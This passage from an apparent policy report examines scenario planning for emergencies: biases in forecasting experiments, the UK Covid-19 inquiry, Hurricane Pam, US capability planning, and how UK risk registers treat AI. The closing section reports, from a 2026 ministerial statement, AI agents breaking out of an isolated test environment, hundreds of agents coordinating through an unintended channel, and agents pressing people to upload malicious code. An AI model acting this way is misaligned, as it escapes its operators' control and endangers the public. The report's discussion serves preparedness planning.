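But the longer list may produce the better estimate. A planner who estimates the chance of "a serious cyberattack" may forget about attacks through suppliers until she sees them written down. Inconsistent estimates show only that at least one of them is wrong. Planners also can't correct the problem by always reducing their totals. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, examined estimates for pairs of possibilities that should have added up to 100%, and found that some totals were too high and others too low.

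### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock tested that advice on political experts and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had the experts imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006) reports that their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but that afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

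The experts had moved from the vague idea of Canada disintegrating to specific stories. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta considers its options with the United States. Each story was believable while an expert was thinking about it, and it was hard to keep all the others in mind.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who are more self-critical and draw on many ideas. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenarios distorted their estimates more. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the distortion was also larger for subject specialists than for other participants, larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and larger when scenarios were more detailed. Open-minded specialists, whom an agency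 would most like to have at a scenario workshop, may therefore be the people who most need protection from its effects.

Making the probabilities add up to 100% does not necessarily correct the distortion. Suppose a planner gives a 20% chance to an attack and 80% to no attack. She then reads stories about four kinds of attack and gives each 15%, while leaving "no attack" at 80%, so her total is 140%. If she divides everything by 1.4, the chance of an attack becomes 43%, more than double her original figure, although she has learned no new facts. When Tetlock pointed out the error, foxes tended to correct it in roughly this way, while hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates.

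It is less clear that the exercise made the experts worse at forecasting. Econlib stresses that they raised their probabilities for events that never happened, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, and the result would have flipped if about 30,000 people had voted the other way, so the foxes' high estimates for secession were not obviously foolish.

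Scenarios also had one clear benefit when Tetlock used them to look backwards. Experts tended to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and imagining how the past could have gone differently partly corrected this. That might help an agency reviewing why it was unprepared, although when experts imagined alternatives to history, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

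Forecasters can learn to check that the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. The Good Judgment Project taught this rule to some of its participants as part of training in scenario development, and trained others in probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year, and *Better forecasting* calls it a rare case in which teaching people about biases improved their judgement. It covered several things at once, so nobody can say how much this rule contributed.

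### Whether several scenarios make people less sure

The distortion Tetlock found might be useful if people started out too sure of themselves. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) suggested using one set of biases to counteract another in this way. A manager who expects a profit margin of 10%, give or take one point, has probably chosen too narrow a range. A vivid story about a price war may make a 4% margin seem more likely than it is, but it will also get her to widen the range. In Schoemaker's experiments, business students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But the two errors may not be the same size, and Tetlock's experts on Canada seem to have overshot.

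Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, appear to have found the opposite. Their 186 participants read zero, one or two scenarios, then forecast how a quantity such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate would change over fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make people less confident than reading one.

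The two experiments partly measured different things. Schoemaker looked at the range of outcomes that people thought possible, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main result concerned how confident people were in their forecast. Extra information can increase both. After reading four scenarios, a planner might decide that a water attack could affect anything from 300,000 to 3 million people, and also feel surer that she understands the problem. The wider range is probably healthy, but the added confidence may not be. Kuhn and Sniezek also had a control group, which Schoemaker did not, and Schoemaker's students were more familiar with their subject.

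An opposing scenario can even strengthen the effect of the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people made more extreme forecasts from a best-case or worst-case scenario, and were more confident in them, when they also saw the opposite scenario. In a related experiment, participants setting production levels made worse decisions when given best-case and worst-case scenarios. They gave the latest figure too much weight and tended to focus on whichever scenario matched it, largely ignoring the other. A planner with one optimistic AI scenario and one disastrous one could make the same mistake after each new model release.

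### Whether scenarios improve choices

Some researchers have studied planners' decisions, since an overconfident planner can still decide well. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) describes an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, so they may only have liked the method better.

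*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compares scenarios with forecasts more directly. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several aims and a very uncertain future. Some used software that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and others used software that presented it as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well over the full range of uncertainties, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is some evidence that scenarios lead people towards the robust plans that Lempert and colleagues recommend.

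Most of these participants were students, and none were affected by the results. The best evidence on professionals comes from Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. They ran one-day workshops at three US transport agencies that wanted advice on real investments over the next thirty years, such as highways, railways and ports. The experts included transport executives, company owners and government planners.

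The experts first filled in a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, at random within each type of organisation. The experts read a brochure and watched a video about their scenario, discussed what it would mean for the region, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. They then filled in the questionnaire again. After lunch they heard about all the scenarios, compared the votes and filled it in a third time.

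At a port that was considering 15 investments, experts changed 71% of their judgements after a morning session on a single scenario, either in what they recommended or in how sure they were. Of the changes to judgements on investments that their group had found useful, 63% were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% were unfavourable, compared with 53% of all changes. Some of this is experts agreeing with their own votes, since they had voted on usefulness themselves, but the agency's advice on a thirty-year investment still depended partly on which scenario each expert happened to receive.

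Experts who began at the highest confidence level changed only about 36% of their judgements, both at the port and at a state transport department. At the state department, experts who began less confident changed nearly 70%. Scenarios may therefore help least with the overconfidence they are supposed to correct, though some of the most confident experts may have been right, or may have received a scenario that matched what they already expected.

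Hearing about all the scenarios barely changed experts' average confidence. At the port, it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, although the experts changed 70% of their individual judgements.

A scenario workshop made experts at a federal agency more interested in flexibility. The 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for a kind of infrastructure, such as ports, without specifying what it would pay for. Experts chose specific projects 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards, while support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

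The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so there was no control group. A day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect, and the questionnaire itself identified the more flexible options. More flexibility may not be an improvement, since an agency that keeps its options open may start slow projects too late.

### What companies' results can show

Companies adopted scenario planning before experiments had tested it. Shell used it before the 1973 oil crisis and became famous for responding well. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used it. Scenario planning was more common among companies that planned further ahead.

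Phadnis and colleagues cite a study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), which found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned higher returns on capital. But successful companies may be more likely to use scenarios because they have the staff and time to do so. Good managers might also be more likely to use scenarios, and make money for other reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to start following companies before they adopt scenario planning. This is difficult because companies often keep their strategy methods private and each uses scenarios in its own way.

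Individual cases have the same problem. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how senior managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios when setting strategy. One of them, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market and did the most to convince them to buy their way into retail. The case shows that a scenario can influence a large investment, but not whether UPS would have done better without it.

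In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper about security planning for AI, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) call this *anchoring*, which means giving too much weight to one starting estimate or scenario. They consider it most likely when planners have only one scenario, but not uncommon with several. They also argue that frightening AI scenarios can make officials ignore probability altogether.

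Companies are now using AI to make their scenarios more vivid. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe how the insurer Unum's British subsidiary used a language model to write accounts of life in the UK in 2040, and made a three-minute AI-generated video for each. The videos helped executives understand the scenarios quickly. But if people think a future is likelier when they can easily imagine it, the videos could also make each future seem likelier than it is.

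Unum's planners chose a 2040 horizon although their strategy ran only to 2030, and Ramirez and colleagues believe that the longer horizon encouraged broader thinking. This is plausible because managers have less reason to defend the current budget when discussing 2040. But no second team did the same exercise with a 2030 horizon, and one of the article's authors is a manager at Unum.

### More scenarios or more detail

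No published experiment seems to have given planners scenarios that differed only in detail, or only in horizon, and then measured how good their plans were. Someone could run one fairly cheaply with teams of emergency planners. Half the teams might get a scenario that describes an attack on a water supply in three details, and the other half the same attack in eight. Within each half, some teams would plan for 2028 and others for 2041. Researchers would then test every team's plan against the same surprise attacks, written by people who hadn't seen the scenarios, and count how many people still had water. The 2041 plans would be harder to judge, since someone would have to make up the technology of 2041 for the test.

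So far, the case for using several scenarios has more experimental support than the case for detail. The fishery participants made more robust choices when they worked with scenarios, and the federal agency's experts moved towards flexible options after seeing several. People who plan from a single scenario tend to favour options that suit it. However, adding scenarios helps only if they are really different. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Such planning encouraged the US to keep its weapons ready to fire at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. A planner whose ten AI scenarios all begin with a stolen model has much the same problem.

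Experiments have mostly tested how detail affects probability estimates, where it does the most harm. Detail may be most useful for finding gaps in a plan. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which exposed hospitals' lack of spare capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities.

Planners can get some of both benefits by separating the estimate of risk from the planning of the response. One group could estimate how likely a broad class of attack is before seeing any scenarios, and planners could base the budget on that estimate. A second group could use several detailed scenarios to decide what to buy and whom to train. If the second group becomes convinced that the risk is much higher, the first should raise its estimate if they found a new fact, such as a route through a supplier that nobody had considered, but not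 if they were only swayed by a memorable video.

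## Past emergencies where plans were too narrow or too general

Real emergencies can show how people cope when something goes wrong, which experiments on how scenarios change people's estimates cannot. The UK's experience of Covid-19 is one of the best documented. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic and can compel officials to hand over documents and testify. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) draws on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses to examine how ready the UK was, and concludes that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

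### Two diseases and the gap between them

Before 2020, the government's risk assessments contained only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease. The table gives the 2019 versions, with examples of what officials had prepared for each.

| | Influenza pandemic | Other emerging disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
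| Other people harmed | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Assumption about stopping it | No countermeasures | Basic contact tracing brings it under control |
| Preparations by January 2020 | A draft emergency law, some plans for handling excess deaths, stockpiles of protective equipment | Contact tracing for small outbreaks, eight specialist hospital beds for airborne diseases |

The figure of 200 deaths came from SARS, a coronavirus disease that broke out in many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed case in the UK. In 2013 the government's advisers on dangerous pathogens said an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but they could not estimate its impact. The Department of Health still used SARS as its only model. Anyone who relied on the assessment could infer that no disease except influenza would cause a pandemic.

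Officials also made different assumptions in the two scenarios about whether the disease could be stopped. For influenza, they described what would happen without countermeasures, because they could not predict how well those would work. The UK's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, went further and assumed that a new influenza virus almost certainly could not be contained. Its planning assumptions implied up to about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million, and its aim was to cope with them. For other diseases, officials assumed that contact tracing, which means finding and isolating the people a patient has met, would work. With only 2,000 cases, it would not take many staff.

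Planners assumed that contact tracing would be pointless against influenza and that a small team could handle it for any other disease, so nobody had a reason to build it on a large scale. Public Health England, the agency responsible for developing tests, expected at most a few hundred cases of a dangerous new disease and never planned for mass testing. The Department of Health had begun to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, but it paused the work to free up staff and had not resumed it by 2020. No exercise in any of the four UK nations rehearsed mass testing, mass tracing or a lockdown.

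Covid-19 could kill on the scale of an influenza pandemic, but some countries slowed it with methods that British officials had reserved for small outbreaks. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and afterwards built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it used this network to find people with Covid-19 and isolated them. The UK had to build mass testing and tracing from nothing during the emergency, and ministers ordered a lockdown without guidelines on when to use one.

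Hallett finds that officials put too much weight on a single scenario. She rejects the defence that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, pointing out that SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. She recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. A pandemic strategy might cover diseases that kill from 0.01% to 10% or more of the people who catch them, and set out possible responses to each. She also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, so that they don't ignore unlikely disasters.

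Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that the secretariat did not have enough staff to write several pandemic scenarios. This is a real constraint, but writing a second scenario for a disease that could kill hundreds of thousands of people seems like a modest amount of extra work.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, said that choosing influenza was a smaller mistake than assuming that nobody could stop a pandemic. He had been in charge of the strategy for eighteen months, so he had a motive to blame the assumptions he inherited. But his predecessor agreed that the assumption was a mistake, and England's chief medical officer "half" agreed. The argument is also plausible, because officials who thought they could slow influenza would have wanted ways to test people and keep them apart, and much of that would have helped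 against a coronavirus. If they had added a coronavirus scenario but still assumed that nothing could stop a pandemic, they might only have planned for deaths from a second disease.

### A "disruption event"

The Welsh Government's planning was instead too general. Its corporate risk register listed threats to its ability to carry out its responsibilities. In 2014 the register named pandemic influenza as one of five examples of national hazards and threats. The 2019 version did not consider influenza separately and used the term "disruption event" for the effects of every kind of civil emergency.

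A manager can't tell from an entry like that whether to arrange boats or nurses, and progress is hard to check. According to Hallett, the scores in the register implied that the Welsh Government thought it had got better at limiting the harm from a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, who later became its permanent secretary, admitted that the risks were "too generalised" and had probably given "inappropriate assurance". He thought the most serious weakness may have been in adult social care's ability to cope with a pandemic. It would have been much harder to mark an entry on care homes as improving without checking how many spare staff they had.

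It is hard to say how much harm the register did. The Welsh Government also relied on the UK-wide risk assessment, and its health department listed pandemic influenza in its own register. The vague wording may have reflected senior officials' inattention to pandemics rather than caused it.

In its 2018–19 register, Northern Ireland's health department warned that health and social care might be unable to respond to "any emergency" because of inadequate planning. This general warning turned out to be right, but the department did too little about it and told the inquiry that it lacked the resources. A more specific warning might not have produced the money, but it would at least have made clear what to ask for.

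General standards can also be too easy to meet. The Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 5*, on a review of American evacuation plans after Hurricane Katrina, reports that states generally met the federal guidelines and had managed many hurricane evacuations, but still lacked adequate plans for a catastrophe on Katrina's scale.

### From fifteen scenarios to thirty-two capabilities

The United States deliberately moved away from detailed scenarios. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered a national system for preparedness, and the Department of Homeland Security wrote fifteen National Planning Scenarios for it. *HSPD-8* (2005), a summary of the system, lists their subjects, including chemical, nuclear and cyber terrorism, natural disasters and pandemic influenza. According to the Heritage Foundation's *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process*, officials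 used the scenarios to identify the capabilities responders would need and to set up exercises that tested them, not to predict the next attack.

The planners used the scenarios to identify tasks, and the tasks to identify capabilities, a method called *capability-based planning*. A capability is the people, equipment, training and other means needed to carry out a task to a set standard. For example, patients would need decontamination after either a chemical attack or a radioactive bomb, so a hospital that can decontaminate patients is better prepared for both.

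President Barack Obama replaced Bush's order in March 2011 with *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8*. It also calls for a capability-based approach, so only the emphasis changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 and the National Preparedness System*, written that October, explains that planners now relied much less on scenarios to decide which capabilities the country needed. They settled on 32 capabilities, such as mass search and rescue. A draft of the new goal mentioned a single "meta-scenario", which the final version reduced to an incident that comes without notice and sets off others.

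The main argument for the change was flexibility, since nobody knows which disaster will come next. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from Paul Davis, a defence analyst at RAND, that military planners can fixate on particular enemies and wars and become less able to adapt. Critics also complained that the fifteen scenarios focused too much on terrorism and left out the long term.

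A detailed scenario can also contain a badly wrong number. Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, objected that the pandemic scenario assumed only 87,000 casualties, when experts' estimates of deaths ran into the millions. The UK, with about a fifth of the US population, was planning for 820,000 deaths in a pandemic. Covid-19 later killed more than a million Americans. A hospital that had stocked equipment based on the American figure would have had far too little.

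Early evaluations of the new approach found that it could be too general. The government carried out a national risk assessment to help choose the capabilities and published a few of the main findings. One was that cyberattacks could be catastrophic in themselves and could also cause other disasters, such as power failures. The Congressional Research Service thought such findings were too broad to help much in deciding which capabilities the country needed, though the full assessment is classified and may be more useful.

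Capabilities are also hard to measure. The Heritage Foundation's *Two Steps Backward*, which criticises Obama's directive, says that the federal government had given states and localities $40 billion but still could not say which capabilities existed, where they were or how good they were. It cites a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that billions more could be spent with the same result. Those problems arose under Bush's system, so they don't show that Obama's was worse, but making the list of capabilities longer or shorter would not fix them.

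Capability-based planning still requires scenarios, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) includes the analysis of many of them in its definition. A year after Obama's directive, Tyszkiewicz, McCleskey and Miller's *Updating the National Planning Scenarios* (2012) still explored ways to keep the fifteen scenarios relevant and flexible. All these evaluations came too early to show whether Americans fared better in disasters after the change.

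### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than 300 officials and volunteers spent a week planning for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter in the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes the exercise and its outcome.

Emergency managers had known for years that a slow, strong hurricane could fill New Orleans with water, because much of the city lies below sea level and its levees would keep the water in. A near miss in 1998 led Louisiana officials to begin work on a plan. They asked FEMA for money in August 2000, and after several false starts the agency paid for an exercise in 2004. The officials had only about six weeks, too little time to write a plan and then test it, so they decided to write it during the exercise.

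The Hurricane Pam scenario was very specific. It described flooding throughout the city, 200,000 to 300,000 people needing evacuation after the storm, and hospitals whose generators would fail before anyone could move the patients. It also predicted 67,000 deaths. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) counts more than 1,500 deaths, so the prediction was around forty times too high. The error probably did little harm, because the most important plans depended on how many people would be stranded rather than how many would die. Two days before Katrina arrived, FEMA staff were already using Pam to judge how bad the storm would be.

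The week produced a 120-page draft plan. IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004), the contractor's compilation of the drafts, states that they are unedited and not official policy. Participants still thought many of the drafts were detailed enough to use. One draft proposed that rescuers take people to the nearest dry ground, from which others would drive them to temporary medical centres. During Katrina, rescuers took thousands of people to dry ground as proposed, and officials opened two of the three planned medical centres.

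The second stage often failed because there were no vehicles. Rescuers left many people on patches of dry ground without food or water, some for days. Planners had foreseen this problem. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, they calculated that they needed 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a storm arrived. New Orleans had reserved buses but didn't have enough qualified drivers. Participants judged their transport planning "less than 10% done". The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

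FEMA postponed a workshop in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, although it had committed more than $1.5 million to the project by then or soon after. Without that delay, the planners might have finished sooner. The Senate's investigators also blame Louisiana, since the state could have considered paying the $15,000 itself. Planners had already dropped six topics from the original exercise, including evacuation before the storm, because FEMA objected to the cost. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports a senator's account that planners had also wanted to simulate levees breaching but had to settle for a milder storm.

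Another reason for leaving out evacuation was that other studies and plans already covered it. *Evacuation Planning, Improvements, and Studies* (Wilmot, 2012) describes how Louisiana first used its regional traffic plan in Hurricane Ivan in 2004, with "questionable results". Officials revised the plan before using it again in Katrina. But a better traffic plan mainly helps people with cars, and about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own.

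The Senate's investigators believe that Pam improved the response to Katrina and would have improved it more if officials had finished the work earlier. The head of IEM, the company that ran the exercise, told them it had saved lives. She had an interest in saying so, but state and local officials also thought that ideas from Pam had reduced the harm. Nobody has counted the lives saved, which would require knowing what rescuers would have done without the drafts.

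### What exercises changed

British officials also found serious problems in an exercise before the real emergency. In October 2016, more than 950 people from national and local government, the health service and prisons spent three days managing an imaginary influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands" of a severe pandemic.

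The exercise began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with the virus already widespread, so participants had no chance to practise stopping it. The assumption behind the 2011 strategy therefore limited what they could learn. Ministers questioned that assumption afterwards. At a meeting in February 2017, they asked officials to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, to consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, and to look at more radical ways of slowing transmission. According to Hallett, the officials' work plan two months later included none of these.

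A new board was supposed to carry out the plan by early 2018. It completed some of the work, including a draft law, but then did not meet for a year. By June 2020, officials had not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, was closer to what happened in 2020 because it simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. It produced twelve follow-up actions, which included working out how to expand testing, writing a briefing on South Korea's response and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some, but never wrote the briefing. The body that represents local councils in England did not hear about the exercise until 2022.

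An exercise in 2003, just after the first British SARS case, had already raised the same issues, including contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes. Hallett concludes that governments had come to treat exercises and the reports on them as ends in themselves. She recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. She also judges that the country would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the earlier lessons, which seems likely but can't be tested.

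Some exercises did lead to changes. In 2015, officials tested how four English hospital centres would manage several Ebola patients at once and found serious problems. Soon afterwards the health service set up a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which included the eight specialist beds. Those beds were a sensible response to a scenario that involved only a few patients.

Pam's planners may have gotten more from their exercise because they left with draft plans that rescuers could use. Cygnus produced a list of tasks for people other than its participants, and those people were soon busy with other work.

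### Detail, a single scenario or a failure to act

Hindsight makes these mistakes look more obvious than they were. Before 2020, experts throughout the Western world advised that influenza was the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett says that it still is. If a severe influenza pandemic had come in 2020, an inquiry might have asked why officials had spent money on coronaviruses. Governments also tend to hold inquiries after things go badly, and a narrow plan that happened to fit the emergency would attract much less attention. The published cases therefore probably make narrow plans look worse than they are.

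Differences in funding, leadership and experience also make it hard to isolate the effect of a planning scenario. British hospitals were close to full in normal winters, and Northern Ireland had no functioning executive from 2017 to early 2020. South Korea's officials and public had learned what a coronavirus could do from a serious outbreak only five years earlier, and a better risk assessment would not have given the UK that experience. Many of the witnesses who explained the failures were also defending their own decisions.

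Asking which failures a different scenario would have prevented helps separate the possible causes. A different scenario would not have supplied bus drivers in New Orleans, where planners already knew they needed them, or completed the unfinished work from Cygnus. These failures happened because nobody with enough money, staff or authority finished the job.

The lack of mass contact tracing is the strongest case against relying on one scenario. Officials never set out to build a system for it because neither of their scenarios required one. Even so, a better scenario might not have been enough, since the Department of Health neglected the actions from Exercise Alice, which were for a coronavirus.

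There is less evidence that detail itself was the problem. The UK's influenza scenario did more harm by assuming that nothing would stop the virus than by giving exact numbers. Pam was much more detailed, and its detail helped planners discover that they needed 1,200 drivers. The American pandemic scenario is a better example of harmful detail, because anyone who trusted its figure of 87,000 would have prepared for too small a disaster. A range would have been safer and almost as easy to use.

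These cases are less useful for deciding how far ahead to plan, because none of the main scenarios had a date. But the lack of a date may have affected which work got done. Pandemic influenza had been at the top of the UK government's list of civil emergencies since 2005, but the government could always postpone planning for it. In 2018 and 2019, the government moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and those preparations had a deadline. Some of the no-deal work later helped against Covid-19, including larger stocks of medicines and about 15,000 extra staff whom departments could redeploy.

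## How governments set the horizon and detail of AI risk assessments

A government that keeps a list of possible emergencies has to decide how far ahead to look and how much detail to give each entry. The UK is a good case study because it publishes much of its method. It has also assessed AI over several horizons, one of which has already passed.

The main public list is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of the confidential National Security Risk Assessment. It contains 95 risks, eight of them linked scenarios, and describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each. Officials score each scenario's impact from 1 to 5 and put its likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%.

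### Two years for attacks, five for accidents

The UK government estimates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years instead of five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

This makes the scores harder to compare than they look. Suppose a flood and a cyberattack each have a 1.5% chance of happening in a given year. The flood, assessed over five years, has a 7.3% chance and falls in the 5–25% band. The cyberattack, assessed over two years, has a 3.0% chance and falls in the 1–5% band. A local planner who looks only at the chart will think the flood is more likely, although the annual risks are identical.

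The rule is also hard to apply to AI. If an AI agent breaks into a network that nobody told it to attack, no person intended the harm, so the five-year period seems to apply. But AI abilities change at least as fast as criminals' plans, which is a reason to use the two-year period instead.

### How the horizon shrank and then grew

In 2019 the UK government merged its two risk assessments, one looking five years ahead and the other twenty. According to an undated government description of the National Security Risk Assessment method, a scenario qualifies only if there is a credible possibility of it happening in the next two years. That generally means at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers have the intent and ability to carry it out and that the UK is vulnerable.

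The minimum probability is very low. If someone estimates a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next ten years, spread evenly, their estimate for the next year is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the minimum. The two-year limit is more restrictive. If they expect all of that risk to come after 2028, the scenario doesn't qualify in 2026. By the time it qualifies, the danger could be two years away or less, and a measure that takes four years to put in place would be late.

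After Covid-19 there was pressure to change the method. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, which published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in 2021, found the system "deficient and too inflexible", according to UK Parliament's announcement, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*. The committee wanted the government to build general preparedness instead of trying to forecast and reduce discrete risks, according to PreventionWeb's summary, *Preparing for extreme risks*. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the government agreed with the "spirit" of this.

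In 2023 the government lengthened the assessment period for non-malicious risks from two years to five. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, welcomed this in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) and asked for chronic risks to be assessed over 15 to 25 years.

But the government kept its list of discrete risks, and the public version grew from 38 entries in 2020 to 89 in 2023, largely because officials published previously confidential risks. Keeping the list was probably right, since the Welsh Government's catch-all "disruption event" had given managers little idea what to prepare. The Lords' complaint is stronger for entries with a single scenario. CLTR pointed out that the 2023 pandemic scenario still used hospitalisation and death rates from the 2011 influenza strategy, although the government's advisers had said in 2018 that they could not rule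 out a deadlier disease.

### How much detail the official method allows

Under its method, the UK Government asks departments for generic scenarios that each represent a whole type of risk, and tries to avoid having several scenarios with very similar consequences. Officials set a risk aside for later review if its description is too specific for them to complete every part of the assessment, or if there is too little evidence to assess it.

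The method also requires scenarios to describe outcomes in enough detail for people to plan, and a scenario can name a place without implying that the event couldn't happen elsewhere. Officials therefore want detail about consequences more than about causes. This fits the earlier calculation about the invented water attack, in which the plan for tankers depended on only three of the eight details.

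The 2026 register has a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, so an official might now have to write a scenario much like that one. She would probably leave out the criminal group, the downloadable model and the maintenance firm, but keep the 1.2 million people and the nine days, because those numbers affect the response. The UK government warns that the standard response could fail to cope if an outage affects hundreds of thousands of customers or lasts for weeks, and that planners may then have to consider moving people to areas with water.

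Scores also influence how specific the plans are. Under the official method, the risks with the highest combined scores are likely to need their own plans, while risks with limited or moderate impact are covered by generic plans for common consequences. Officials decide case by case for severe but less likely risks. This is a sensible way to ration planners' time, but it depends on the scores being roughly right. In 2019 the scenario for a new infectious disease assumed 200 deaths, and officials planned accordingly. A new kind of AI incident would be at least as hard to score.

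### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 such risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI. It gives no likelihoods because officials consider probabilistic assessment less effective for systemic, enduring risks.

The AI entry is very broad. It says that in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, and openly available models could help less skilled attackers. It lists job losses and an AI arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties. It gives no dates for any of these and includes no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The measures it lists are examples that may not reflect current policy.

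Organisations that want more specific scenarios have to write their own. The government suggests choosing several chronic risks, writing short stories about how they might combine, and tracing the consequences from one to twenty years ahead. In its example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks up victims' data until they pay, while a skills shortage leaves firms unable to hire enough cybersecurity staff. A hospital could learn a lot from this exercise, but if every hospital invents its own scenario, nobody can add up the results to find out whether the country has enough cybersecurity staff.

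AI also appears indirectly in the main register. Whoever is responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse, so the water entry should account for AI-assisted hackers. This requirement partly addresses CLTR's 2023 complaint that AI was missing from the acute risks. It works less well when AI itself causes an emergency than when someone uses AI as a tool.

In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) was asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He answered, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that AI was a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include such scenarios.

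Which list a scenario appears on affects who prepares for it. The science department may have thought carefully about an AI agent that acts without instructions, but it doesn't run hospitals or waterworks. The national register is for businesses, charities and local emergency planners, as well as central government. A water company that plans from it will find a scenario for a cyberattack on its own industry but none involving such an agent.

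In March, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, answered a question about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described research at the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals. The research may help prevent an emergency, but it doesn't determine who would be in charge during one, and he named no mechanism for coordinating departments.

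### The case for an acute AI scenario

By September, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) was telling Parliament about real incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had meant to give them. Some agents tried to get people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

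These were discrete events, so they fit the government's definition of an acute risk. A serious event might also need an unusual response. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident with AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

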